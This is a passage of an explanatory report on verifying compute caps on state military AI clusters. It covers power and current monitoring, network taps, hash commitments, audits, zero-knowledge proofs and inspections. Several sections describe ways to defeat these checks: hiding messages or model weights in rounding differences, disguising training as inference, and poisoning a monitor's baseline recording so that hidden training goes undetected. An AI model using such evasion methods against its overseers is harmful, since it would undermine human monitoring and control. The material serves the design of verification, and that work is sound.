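The largest remaining leak is through the text the AI model writes. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so running the same request again can produce a slightly different answer. An auditor who repeats a request has to tolerate small differences, and a cheat can hide a message in them. The inventors estimate this leak at about 0.1 bit per output token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days. This assumes the cluster is fully busy and the cheat controls every answer. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

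The example cluster has a tenth as many chips, so its leak would be 4 megabits per second. A model with 400 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, would leak in about 19 days, and the cluster runs inference for 265 days. The Prover state could close most of this gap by making its inference exactly repeatable. It would have to log details such as the software version and which requests the chips processed together. The inventors cite recent open-source software from the Chinese company DeepSeek as a sign that this doesn't have to slow a large model much.

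During the 100-day training run, the cluster answers no requests from outside, so the leak through its answers nearly disappears, but so does most of the evidence. Data go in and weights come out months later, and the hashes from the edge of the building show very little about what happens in between. If the state trained a second model there, the tap would have nothing to record until that model left the building, and a military that used it there would never need to move it. Someone could also carry the weights out on a disk, though the design assumes that guards and physical monitoring prevent this.

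To show what happened during training, a tap therefore has to go inside the cluster. After each training step, the chips exchange their proposed changes to the weights so that they all apply the same update. This exchange distinguishes training from inference. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes recording it, along with the copies of the weights that the cluster saves during training. The traffic is so heavy that the taps would probably have to sample it randomly. It is not yet clear whether passive splitters work reliably at the speeds of these links.

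Baker and colleagues add that tapping all communication between chips would require engineers to redesign proprietary parts that sit next to the chips or share their packaging, and that the taps need either unencrypted data or the key. A military may be willing to let a rival's processor hash the data that leaves the building, but these taps would have the same kind of processor read pieces of the classified model.

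Memory tests could help detect a second model hidden on the declared chips. The Verifier state's equipment fills all spare memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at short notice. A chip that had kept a second model in that space would be missing some of the data and could not return it in time. Testing a group of servers this way takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for disks, so the parties could do it when the declared run ends and inference begins. The test works only if the chip cannot fetch the missing data from a neighbouring machine, and nobody has yet shown that timing can reliably distinguish fetched data from data stored locally.

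### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, so a trusted meter on the power line should roughly indicate how much the cluster computed. Suppose the estimate were accurate to within 5% of the cluster's annual capacity. At the usual 40% utilisation, that capacity is 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the error is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an eighth of the cap. The declared run leaves 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP unused. If the state used the whole error to hide extra computation, it would still be under the cap. The extra computation would also be less than half of the unused amount, which is the buffer that Baker and colleagues recommend against a combination of small violations. If the state had declared a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, however, the same error could hide a breach.

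Unfortunately, a power meter alone is much less accurate than that. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, assumed a perfect meter and worked out how much hidden computing it would still fail to exclude. An operation has no fixed energy cost. The cost depends on the length of the numbers, their values, where the chip stores them and the voltage, and the operator controls all of these. A cheat can run the declared work as economically as possible and spend the energy it saves on hidden work. The most it can hide is

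hidden operations = (declared operations × uncertainty in their energy cost + uncertainty in the overhead) ÷ energy cost of one hidden operation.

Overhead means cooling, idle power and so on. The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free.

An example with invented figures shows how much work this uncertainty can hide. Suppose the declared work uses 40% of the cluster's rated capacity all year and takes somewhere between 0.8 and 1.0 picojoules per operation (a picojoule is a trillionth of a joule). Suppose also that a hidden operation uses 0.5 picojoules and that the Verifier state knows the overhead exactly. The cheat can then hide 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 16% of the rated capacity. At a rated capacity of 6.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, that is about 10²⁶ FLOP of hidden work a year, enough to train a second model right up to the cap.

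Kimpson and colleagues measured how widely the energy used for computation varies on Nvidia's A100, an older chip. In the worst case, meter readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's rated capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work may use shorter numbers, which the chip processes faster. One cheating schedule that matched the energy use of honest work hid work equal to at least 41% of rated capacity. The researchers then gave the Verifier state increasing help, such as the ability to rerun the declared work at a known voltage and clock speed. With the most help, the worst-case figure fell to 5.9%.

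If that share held for the example cluster, the hidden work could still reach 3.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the 3.1 × 10²⁵ needed to break the cap. The calculation is conservative because it assumes that every uncertainty favours the cheat at once. But it also assumes that the declared work took place. If the Prover state pretended to do inference and trained instead, the energy use could look normal. So even a very good meter cannot replace a check on the declared work, and for a classified run that check means giving someone or something access to the code and data.

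### Recognising training by its pattern

Changes in power use over time reveal more than the total. As of April 2026, according to the taxonomy, no published study had measured how often power-based detection of training raises false alarms. Several experiments have since begun to measure this.

For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of work unrelated to AI. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not been trained on. Training is recognizable mainly when the chip updates the weights, because memory speed limits that step and the current briefly drops in a way that does not happen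 during inference.

They then tried to disguise training as inference in four ways, for instance by slowing it down or mixing it with real inference. All four disguises slowed training, by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained on the other three, which caught three of the four at least 99% of the time. The hardest to catch was a mix of inference and LoRA, a fine-tuning method that changes only a small set of added weights. The classifier caught it 48% to 88% of the time, and adding a rule that looked for the brief drop in current raised that to at least 98%. Diluted LoRA would suit a military that adapts a finished commercial model, as the Pentagon plans to. Such fine-tuning uses so little computing that it would seldom break the cap, but it would matter under an agreement that restricted what a model may learn.

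A probe on every chip would be expensive and intrusive. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a single meter on a whole data centre's supply. In large-scale training, the chips all compute and then all exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular pattern. Inference doesn't produce this pattern. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1% of cases. The meter needs to take only two readings a second.

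Of eight ways to hide the rhythm of training, only one worked well, which was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. It concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a whole day the detection method still caught at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale tests, the disguise also required 93% to 267% more computing to produce an equally good model. At that rate, the example state would need 87 to 165 days of disguised training to match 45 days of ordinary training, and would risk detection each day. These results depend on a computer model of a data centre, though, and the method would also flag other work with a similar rhythm.

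Both methods look for signs of training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead looked for any departure from the declared work. The Verifier state records the chip's current while it does its declared work, and an alarm goes off whenever the current later looks different, so the Verifier state does not have to guess how a cheat might disguise training. In a day of recordings from one H200, Kimpson hid 188 episodes of training, some only five seconds long, among declared inference. The monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

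The weak point is the original recording. Kimpson found that slipping about 90 seconds of training into the half hour of recordings that set the alarm level was enough to make the monitor miss the best-disguised training completely. The monitor raised no extra alarms to suggest a problem, and it still reacted to undisguised training, so a simple test would have suggested that it was working. Somebody the Verifier state trusts would have to watch the chip while the recording is made. The Prover state would have to declare every kind of work the chip does, because anything it leaves out will set off the alarm. A military may find that declaration harder to accept than the probe.

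False alarms would also be a problem on a large cluster. One alarm in 8.8 hours is too little data to estimate a reliable rate, but at that rate 20,000 separately monitored chips would raise about 2,300 alarms an hour. The Verifier state could ignore alarms from single chips and react only when thousands go off together, as they would in a large training run. It would then need another way to detect cheating that spread the work thinly.

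### The hardware pilots

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, a post from the second half of 2026, describes two organisations that are assembling some of this equipment. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot on a rack of H200 chips. Network taps record the traffic, and a second computation checks whether the declared model produced the recorded answers, allowing for rounding differences. The firm is also working on packet hashing, power analysis and memory wiping.

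The startup Lucid Computing runs a testbed on racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to defeat the equipment, controls the technical side of the test plan and publishes its findings, including failures. The earlier pilot with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had no red team.

The post gives no results from either project. Outside researchers made the H200 measurements (Gargiulo and Kulp; Kimpson) on a chip that Amodo hosts, and they tested power probes, not the taps. Kimpson's model had 168 million weights, less than a two-thousandth of the 400 billion in the example, and ran on a single chip. A training run near the cap would need thousands of chips working together.

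## Sealing the records and opening them in a dispute

The chips and the instruments around them produce records that the Prover state will want to keep secret. But if it only stores them in its own archive, it can rewrite them when the Verifier state asks about them. Commitments prevent this by requiring the Prover state to hand over hashes of its records during the run, which fixes their contents before it knows which ones will be checked.

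On the example cluster, the whole procedure could look like this:

1. Every hour, each of the 20,000 chips (or the network taps around them) produces a log entry of what the chip did.
2. The Prover state condenses the hour's 20,000 entries into a single hash and sends it to the Verifier state.
3. It stores the plain entries in its own building, with everything an auditor would need to repeat the work: the code, the data and saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints.
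4. Some days later, a random draw picks a few entries. The Prover state has to produce them, but only inside a secure evaluation room in the same building.
5. Computers in the room check that each entry matches its hash, repeat the work it describes, and release a pass or a fail.

A year of hourly hashes is 8,760 lines of 64 characters, about half a megabyte of text, so a site with no outside connection could send them by courier. But the courier should come often, because the Prover state can rewrite a record until its hash leaves the site.

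### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear negotiators faced the same difficulty earlier. They want a complete list of sites and weapons at the start, but the state that writes the list fears giving its enemy a set of targets. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored how a state could commit to its warhead inventory early without revealing it. *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) then worked out a scheme for North Korea.

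A grid of 151,200 points, about a mile apart, covers the map of North Korea, and every point has an entry. Perhaps 100 to 200 entries would describe a real site, and the rest would record that nothing is there. North Korea hashes each entry, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until only one hash, the root, is left. This structure is called a hash tree. Changing any entry changes the root, so diplomats who hand over the root on a piece of paper have committed their country to the entire list.

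To open one entry, North Korea shows that entry and one neighbouring hash from each of the tree's 18 levels. The United States recomputes the path up to the root and confirms that the entry was in the original declaration, but learns nothing about the other sites. The entries also have layers. The outer layer might give the type of site and a hash of an inner layer that lists the warheads and missiles. North Korea could therefore reveal a site's location one month and its contents several months later, just before an inspection.

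If the United States suspects a particular place, it can name the coordinates, and North Korea can show whether it declared a site there. If no site was declared, a special inspection follows. Philippe and colleagues argue that the risk of this inspection gives North Korea a reason to submit a complete list from the start. A later paper, *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025), combines commitments with zero-knowledge proofs to track individual warheads.

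These are designs, so they provide no evidence of how a state behaves when a rival asks it to open an entry. Checking an entry is also harder for AI than for missiles. Inspectors can visit a missile site, but a chip's computation is over by the time they arrive, so an auditor can only repeat it or compare the entry with other evidence.

### Salts, dates and a place for every chip-hour

A chip log can use the same method as the map. The tree has a fixed place for every registered chip in every hour, and each place gets an entry even if the chip was idle or broken, so the Prover state can't leave out an hour unnoticed. A tree for 20,000 chips has 15 levels, so opening one entry requires showing 15 other hashes, which total fewer than 1,000 characters.

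A log entry is as easy to guess as a bare FLOP total, so the Prover state has to add a long random number, called a salt, before hashing it. Suppose that everything in an unsalted entry is predictable except the number of operations, which could take a trillion values. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that the specialised chips used to mine Bitcoin compute up to 200 trillion hashes per second. Even at a hundredth of that speed, one such chip could try them all in half a second. Every entry needs its own salt, because opening an entry reveals its salt and a neighbour's hash. If the two entries shared a salt, the Verifier state could start guessing the neighbour's contents.

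When a hash arrives, the Verifier state knows that the record existed by then, but the Prover state could have made up a year of logs in advance. In the North Korean scheme, each entry also contains a random number supplied by an outside party, so it can't be older than that number. A new number every hour would date each chip record to within about an hour, or to within the time between courier deliveries if the hashes travel by hand. The Prover state also signs each commitment together with a hash of the previous one, which ties it to all the earlier ones.

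The two states may not trust the same hash function. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each state propose one and that they combine the two so that the result stays secure as long as either function does.

The parties also have to decide how much work each hash covers. The hourly entries here are a compromise between the number of hashes to store and the work needed to check each one. A hash for every packet of network traffic would be quick to check, but the Verifier state would have to store an enormous number of them. Monthly hashes would take almost no storage, but checking a single one would mean repeating a month of work.

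### How many entries to open

Suppose that a share p of the entries is false and that the draw picks k entries at random. Each draw misses the false ones with probability 1 − p, so all k draws miss with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

If 0.1% of the entries are false, the Verifier state has a 96% chance of catching at least one with 3,200 draws. If 10% are false, it has a 99% chance with only 44 draws. These chances don't depend on the total number of entries, so a cluster ten times larger needs no more draws to detect the same share.

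The example cluster declared 265 days of inference, and 45 days of hidden training would break the cap. If the Prover state spread the hidden training evenly over the 265 days, 17% of the inference entries would be false.

| False share of inference entries | Hidden training in the year | Draws for a 99% chance of catching it |
|---|---|---|
| 17% | 45 days, enough to break the cap | 25 |
| 10% | 26.5 days | 44 |
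| 1% | 2.7 days | 459 |
| 0.1% | 6.4 hours | 4,603 |

Checking a FLOP cap takes few draws, but checking a rule about what a model may be used for would take far more, because even a few hours of forbidden use might matter.

The formula assumes that every false entry fails when the room tests it and that the Prover state can't predict the draw. If the test caught only half of the false entries, the first row would require 52 draws instead of 25. To make the draw unpredictable, *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, takes random numbers from a public source that produces them only after the commitment. UNIDIR's *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) proposes public random numbers for choosing which missile silos a state should show to be empty. Two rivals could also generate the numbers jointly, as they would for the network device.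 Further draws should remain possible throughout the year, because a state that knows it has faced its last one can cheat safely until January.

### Testing an entry that nobody reads

An opened entry may expose the classified model, so no foreign official can be allowed to see the entry. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a secure evaluation room containing at least three computers with different hardware, software and suppliers. The Prover state, the Verifier state and a third party each trust a different computer. The computers connect to the outside only through guarded optical links. Passive splitters give them all the same input, and the room releases a verdict only if they all agree. By default, the verdict contains little more than the hashes of the entries that passed or failed.

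A computer simple enough to trust is too slow to repeat AI work, so each side pairs one with fast commercial chips that it does not trust. The trusted computer sends the chips the inputs of the claimed calculation but withholds the claimed result, so that a tampered chip has to do the calculation instead of just returning the expected answer.

Repeating inference takes fairly little computing time. The original model generated its answer one token at a time, but the computers in the room can process the finished answer all at once, which is often three to five times faster.

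Training takes more work, as the example shows. A checkpoint of a model with 400 billion weights takes up about 5.6 terabytes, including the running averages that training methods usually keep for each weight. Saving one every hour for 100 days fills 13,400 terabytes. At the price *Fingerprinting* uses, the hard drives cost about €240,000, which is very little compared with the $600 million cost of the cluster's chips. The computing is harder. If each side's machine in the room has 128 of the same chips, repeating one hour of the cluster's training takes six and a half days. The draft suggests the room could be as small as three server racks, which would be tight for a model of this size.

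*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a way to reduce the work done in the room. The trainer stores only occasional checkpoints and recomputes a missing one when an auditor asks for it. On the example cluster, the Prover state would commit to a hash of the weights after every training step, or about once a second. When the draw picked a step, the state would restart from the last hourly checkpoint, train forward to that step on its own cluster, and show that the result matched the hash. The room would then repeat only that step, in under three minutes. Eleven draws a week would take about 3% of the cluster's time. This works only if the cluster can reproduce its own training to the last digit.

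### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Rounding makes honest runs differ because the result can depend on the order in which a chip adds numbers. For example, a chip that keeps three significant digits can get two different answers when it adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and the second 4 is lost in the same way. If it starts with 4 + 4, it then adds 1,000 to get 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. The order can depend on the type of chip, the software and how many requests the chip is processing together. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which the same request, run 1,000 times on the same software with the random choices switched off, produced 80 different answers.

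Their own method accepts small differences and measures how large they are. A model normally picks each token partly at random. If the auditor uses the same random numbers as the original run, over 98% of the tokens match exactly. The auditor first measures the remaining differences on runs known to be honest, then flags anything outside that range. In tests, 300 tokens were enough to tell almost perfectly whether someone had secretly swapped in a copy of the model compressed to 4-bit weights. The method became less sensitive when the honest range had to cover different types of chip. For one of the three models, it could then no longer reliably detect a slight change in how randomly the model picked its tokens, though such a small change wouldn't matter under a FLOP cap.

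Karvonen and colleagues tested only inference. In training, each step starts from the weights the last one produced, so small differences can build up. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, therefore compare the weight changes that training proposes instead of the weights themselves. They ran honest training on ten types of chip to measure how much the proposed changes differ, and used the results to set a tolerance. In new settings, the same tolerance wrongly rejected 0.055% of honest work on average and 1.1% in the worst case. With evidence saved only every 2,000 steps, the check caught every attack they tried, including one designed by someone who knew the tolerance. Their setting is easier than the military one because the customer wrote the training plan and supplied the data, and the auditors may read everything in a dispute.

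The alternative is to remove the differences. *A system overview* argues that the detailed log needed to close the leak through the model's answers would also make a re-run exact. A commenter on the draft objected that a single unpredictable component would prevent this, and that any software update might introduce one. The commenter later conceded the point for inference but not for training. Without exact repetition, the Prover state can't use the recomputed checkpoints that make a one-step test possible, so the room would have to re-run long stretches of training, which takes much more computation.

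### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof would make the room unnecessary. It is a mathematical way for the Prover state to convince the Verifier state that a calculation on committed data was correct, without revealing the data or letting a foreign computer touch the model. The Prover state writes the calculation as a huge set of equations over whole numbers and shows that it knows values that satisfy all of them. In one common technique, the Verifier state sends random challenges, and a prover with a false result would almost certainly fail to answer one of them.

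The difficulty is the time and memory needed to produce the proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, November 2026) compares the existing systems. The best documented one for fine-tuning is *VeriLoRA* (2025), which covers the LoRA method. For models with 3 to 13 billion weights, it takes 122 to 249 seconds to prove a single step, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. When Xia and colleagues ran it on a 13-billion-weight model with longer texts, one step took 327 seconds to prove and needed more memory than a 40-gigabyte chip has.

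If the factor of 1,000 held for the example run, proving all of it on the same cluster would take about 270 years. Proving just one randomly chosen second of training would take about 17 minutes, and 44 such proofs would take 12 hours. These times are only calculations so far, because the fine-tuning systems in the survey run on at most four chips and none of them proves full training of a large model. In older work, proving one full training step of a small image classifier took about 15 minutes.

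Proofs of inference are much more advanced. *A system overview* calculates that ten chips running at the speed of a 2024 system could prove about 1,100 answers a day from a model with 13 billion weights. If all of them passed, the Verifier state could be 95% sure that less than 0.28% of that day's answers were false. The company Attestable now reports proving 53 tokens per second on one H100 for a model with 31 billion weights.

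*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove training steps by proving a finished model's test score. The trainer commits to the model, the auditor then chooses the test questions, and the trainer proves how the model scored. Proving the main operations takes 41 to 59 seconds for models with about one billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. This could help with an agreement that limited what models can do, but not with a FLOP cap, because the score does not show how much computing went into the model. A state could also commit to a weaker model than the one it uses.

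Two technical problems would particularly concern a military. Most of these systems require the Prover state to publish the model's architecture, meaning the number and arrangement of its layers. The proofs also use whole numbers while the chips use rounded decimals, so a proof covers a slightly different calculation from the one that ran. Reproducing the chips' exact rounding inside a proof is still an open problem.

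### A ladder for disputes

Sooner or later an entry will fail its test, and the two states need to have agreed in advance what happens then. *A system overview* asks for a procedure that reveals more at each stage and always ends by attributing the failure to either a technical error or malice. It leaves the procedure itself open, partly because it regards the question as political. For the example cluster, a ladder might have these stages, with illustrative numbers:

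| Stage | What triggers it | What the Prover state opens | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine draw | A joint random number picks 11 entries a week | The entries, inside the room only | The three computers |
| Named challenge | The Verifier state picks up to ten entries a quarter and gives no reasons | The same | The three computers |
| Repeat test | Three failures among the last 44 entries opened | The failed entries' outer layer (chip, hour, type of work) and the chips' repair records | Engineers from both states |
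| Wider sample | The failures persist on other machines | Several hundred entries from the same chips and weeks, inside the room | The three computers |
| Inspection | The wider sample shows a pattern, or the Prover state refuses a stage | The building and the chips, under agreed rules | Inspectors, including some from a third state |

Named challenges let the Verifier state use what it has learned from satellites or intercepted signals. It can add harmless hours to its list to hide which one it had information about. The quarterly limit exists because a rival with unlimited challenges could use them to spy or to disrupt the cluster.

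The rule of three failures follows from the error rates. Suppose honest entries fail 1.1% of the time, the worst rate that Su and colleagues measured. If a single failure started a dispute, an honest state would face a dispute in 38% of sets of 44 draws. Requiring three failures cuts this to about 1.3%, and a state that falsified 17% of its entries would still reach three failures 98.6% of the time. But the count always covers the latest 44 entries and is updated with every draw, so an honest state would have roughly a 30% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The next stage should therefore be a quiet technical check, not a public accusation.

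Engineers can tell a fault from cheating mostly by the pattern of failures. A faulty chip produces scattered failures that disappear when another machine repeats the work, while a false entry fails on every machine. Hidden training near the cap also needs thousands of chips at once, so its failures would cluster in the same hours. Engineers can also compare the number of failures with the expected rate. *Fingerprinting* uses a figure of one unexpected failure per 50,000 chip-hours, which is about ten a day for the example cluster. Even if every failure destroyed a full day of that chip's records, less than 0.05% of the year's entries would be missing. A state that claimed to have lost 2% of its records to broken hardware would need to explain the difference.

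Another commenter on the draft worried that a cheat could hide among the false alarms until the Verifier state learned to ignore them. That is a serious problem under a rule about how a model is used, because software has to judge what an answer was for. It is less serious under a FLOP cap. A cheat that kept the false share down to 2%, where it would look much like ordinary error, would gain about five days of hidden training a year, but it needs 45.

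The draft treats a challenge as failed if the Prover state can't produce the entry or the entry doesn't match its hash. This rule is necessary because a cheating state would otherwise refuse to open exactly the entries that were false. An honest state may still have a good reason to refuse, for example if an entry shows what its planners did on the eve of an operation. The ladder can allow for that by counting each refusal as one of the failures it tolerates, but it should not allow refusals in addition to those failures. If the cheat with 17% false entries could veto two of the 44 draws and still have two failures forgiven, its chance of escaping would rise from 1.4% to 11%. Refusing a whole stage, however, leads directly to an inspection.

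If the three computers disagree, the draft's rule is that nothing leaves the room, so either state could block a verdict by making its own computer malfunction. Each malfunction also reveals one bit of information, because people outside can tell that the verdict is missing, and a hostile Verifier state could use this to leak secrets very slowly. The draft therefore proposes an agreed limit on such faults, with an investigation once either side exceeds it. A majority vote, which Su and colleagues use among their auditors, would prevent blocking, but it would leave the third party's computer to decide most disputes between two rivals.

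### False records, late openings and stolen archives

A seal proves that a record has not changed since the Prover state committed to it, but not that the record was true in the first place. Repeating randomly chosen work can test that, and the evidence suggests that no weaker check is enough. Nguyen and colleagues forged training runs by copying the statistics of genuine ones, and none of the statistical detectors they tried could tell the difference. Re-running random segments caught the forgeries about as often as the formula predicts. However, their models had at most 500,000 weights, and the full system still rejected up to 4.4% of honest runs. They also cite earlier research in which attackers fooled a similar re-running check with training logs that took less compute to produce than honest training. A state cheating on a compute cap would want such logs because it could present them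 as records of permitted work and use the freed chips for something else.

Sealed records can also be true but incomplete. The tree has a place for every chip-hour, so the Prover state can't omit an hour, but a chip could do the work in its entry and train a second model in the rest of the hour. To rule this out, auditors have to compare the work in the entry with what the chip could have done in an hour, and check the result against power readings and memory tests. These checks don't cover chips that the state never registered, which have no place in the tree.

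Another objection is that the evidence may come too late. Militaries like to delay the release of sensitive records. If the Prover state could withhold its entries for six months, it would have time to finish 45 days of hidden training and put the model into service before anyone opened the first entry. With the weekly draws above, a state that used the whole cluster for hidden training would fail all 11 tests in the first week. If it spread the training over the year, it would very probably reach three failures within four weeks, after completing less than five of the 45 days. A state that declares a run of 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP is harder to catch in time, because it needs only about two weeks of hidden training. Spread over the year, that training would trigger the ladder within four weeks only 43% of the time, and within twelve weeks about 90% of the time. Detection would still probably come before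 the hidden training finished, but only if the records open within days or weeks.

The archive is an attractive target for theft. Hourly checkpoints from the 100-day run would give a thief 2,400 versions of the classified model, stored next to the data and code that produced them. The hashes held abroad are useless to a thief as long as the salts stay secret, so the risk is theft from the Prover state's own building. The state can reduce that risk by keeping fewer records. Nguyen and colleagues hold each draw soon after the commitment and let the trainer delete everything that wasn't picked, which cut storage by a factor of 5 to 17. If the example state kept four weeks of checkpoints, it would have about 670 at any time.

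Deleting records, however, limits what the Verifier state can check later. *A system overview* lists as an advantage that auditors can re-examine old records with better software, since a cheat would have to anticipate methods that don't exist yet. If the archive only went back four weeks, the Verifier state also couldn't name an hour that its intelligence service learned about two months later.

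## Admitting inspectors from states both sides trust

A signed log cannot prove how many chips are in a building or that a network tap is attached to the right cable, so someone has to go in and check. The Prover state will not want that person to be an official of its rival, who may well be an intelligence officer, and the Verifier state will not rely on the Prover's own staff. The obvious compromise is to use inspectors from one or more third states.

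Inspection is appealing largely because it needs little new technology. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technical tools that don't exist yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates periodic inspection as deployable now, but notes that it takes a lot of labour and can't monitor a site continuously. It also describes a more demanding audit, with short-notice visits, destructive tests of hardware samples and monitoring designed to detect active deception. The researchers who proposed this audit don't think it is feasible yet.

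### What inspectors could do in the building

The example cluster's 20,000 chips would fill about 2,500 servers of eight chips each. Before a visit, the Prover state hands over a floor plan and a register of serial numbers. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) adapts the nuclear inspectors' routine to chips. Inspectors pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips, to check whether any registered chips have gone missing. They also search for unregistered chips by counting what is in the server rooms and looking into the rooms that supposedly hold none. Meanwhile, colleagues guard the exits so staff can't wheel equipment out of a room before the inspectors reach it.

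The sample can be small. Suppose the Prover state moved 3,400 chips to another building after the declared run, which is 17% of the cluster and enough to break the cap. As with the log entries, 25 random picks would expose the gap 99% of the time. A full count would take four inspectors about ten hours at a minute per server, and they would have to open some servers to confirm that each holds eight chips.

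A label with a serial number is easy to forge, so the chip should identify itself through attestation, in which it signs a random number that the inspector enters. The inspector can unplug the server's network cables first, so that the Prover state can't pass the number to a chip elsewhere. The signature then has to come from that server, unless someone has hidden a radio in it. The Verifier state can check the signature at home, so it doesn't have to take the inspector's word that the signature is valid.

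Inspectors can also watch technicians install the taps and meters, but one side could have tampered with a device before installation, while it had the device to itself. The standard remedy in arms control is random selection. Suppose the Prover state builds ten identical devices, and the inspectors pick one at random to install and three others to take away and dismantle. If dismantling always exposes tampering, the Prover state's best plan is to rig two of the ten, which gives only a 13% chance that the installed device is rigged and the three dismantled ones are clean.

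The inspectors could also take away a random sample of chips for a laboratory to examine. If the state had altered 3,400 of its chips, a sample of 25 would very probably include one. Replacing those 25 would cost $750,000. The laboratory would strip each chip layer by layer, scan it and compare the result with the design, a comparison that Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem. A military will also hesitate to let used parts leave a classified site. An AI chip's main memory loses its contents soon after the power goes off, but a server's disks and some of its smaller chips keep theirs, so the state would want to remove those first.

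Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit nuclear plants during construction to check for secret rooms or pipes, and Baker and colleagues suggest doing the same for data centres. Once a building is finished, inspectors can do little more than compare its inside and outside measurements.

### What they could not establish by looking

An inspector can't tell by looking whether a rack of chips is training a model or answering questions, and a screen in the control room shows only what the host's software displays. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) treats the lack of anything to measure as the main flaw in proposals for an "IAEA for AI". Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, but an AI model's capabilities have no physical equivalent. A new agency would therefore have the IAEA's structure without the measurements that make its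 findings credible.

Inspectors could check part of the agreement by looking at how the servers are connected. Scher and colleagues point out that training, with the methods of 2025, needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. A 400-billion-weight model stored at two bytes per weight takes up 800 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two servers are enough to run the model. During the 265 days of inference, technicians could leave the servers connected in pairs, unplug the faster cables between the pairs, and let inspectors put numbered seals over the empty sockets. An intact seal would be good evidence that nobody had used that socket for training. The IAEA relies on seals in the same way, with more than 23,000 in nuclear facilities.

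Seals would be weaker evidence if developers learned to train well over slow connections, and Baker and colleagues already note growing success in spreading training over many small clusters. The military would also be unable to switch its chips to other uses at short notice. Still, an inspector can report a broken seal without knowing anything about the model.

### The MIRI draft as a worked text

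In a challenge inspection, one state demands access because it suspects another of cheating. The most detailed text on such inspections for AI comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. There are two versions: *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. The rules are in *Article X*, and most are the same in both versions. The table applies them to the example cluster.

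| Rule | What it would mean for the example cluster |
|---|---|
| The host must grant access within 24 hours of the call | Staff have time to wipe the weights, but not to remove the servers |
| Meanwhile, officials may watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave | Chips can't leave by a known exit, but a rival may learn who works there |
| The inspected state and the state that asked must both approve the inspectors | Either can cause delay by rejecting names |
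| At most 20 challenge inspections a year in one party's territory | One every 18 days, which is plenty for one site but not for a large country |
| Inspectors pass on only what is pertinent to the agreement | The team has to decide what is pertinent |

An eight-chip server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the cluster's servers weigh some 325 tonnes. Nobody could move them past guarded gates unnoticed in a day. But an operator could stop a forbidden run and erase it in minutes, so a challenge inspection is much better at finding undeclared chips than undeclared work. The team would depend on the sealed logs to detect undeclared work.

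Rivals can argue for years over a number like the limit of 20, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when negotiating a nuclear test ban. The draft lets its governing council change the limit.

The two versions differ on who can order an inspection. In the version published with the book, a majority of a 15-member council can order one. Five seats belong to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, but none of them has a veto on this council. Scher and colleagues require consensus in a council whose first members are the United States and China. As their article is worded, either country could block an inspection of its own data centre. That makes their draft easier for a great power to sign but makes inspections much less useful for checking that power's compliance.

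MIRI modelled its article on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed the convention's default, under which a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council vote against it within 12 hours. Yet no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. Publicly accusing another state strains relations, and an inspection that finds nothing embarrasses the accuser.

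Scher and colleagues expect that militaries may not want any monitoring of their data centres, so their draft allows more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at classified sites. Inspectors therefore have the least access to the sites that a rival suspects most. The draft also requires operators to switch chips off if the available methods can't show that their use is permitted. A military would resist this as firmly as it would resist a device that halts the chips at the cap.

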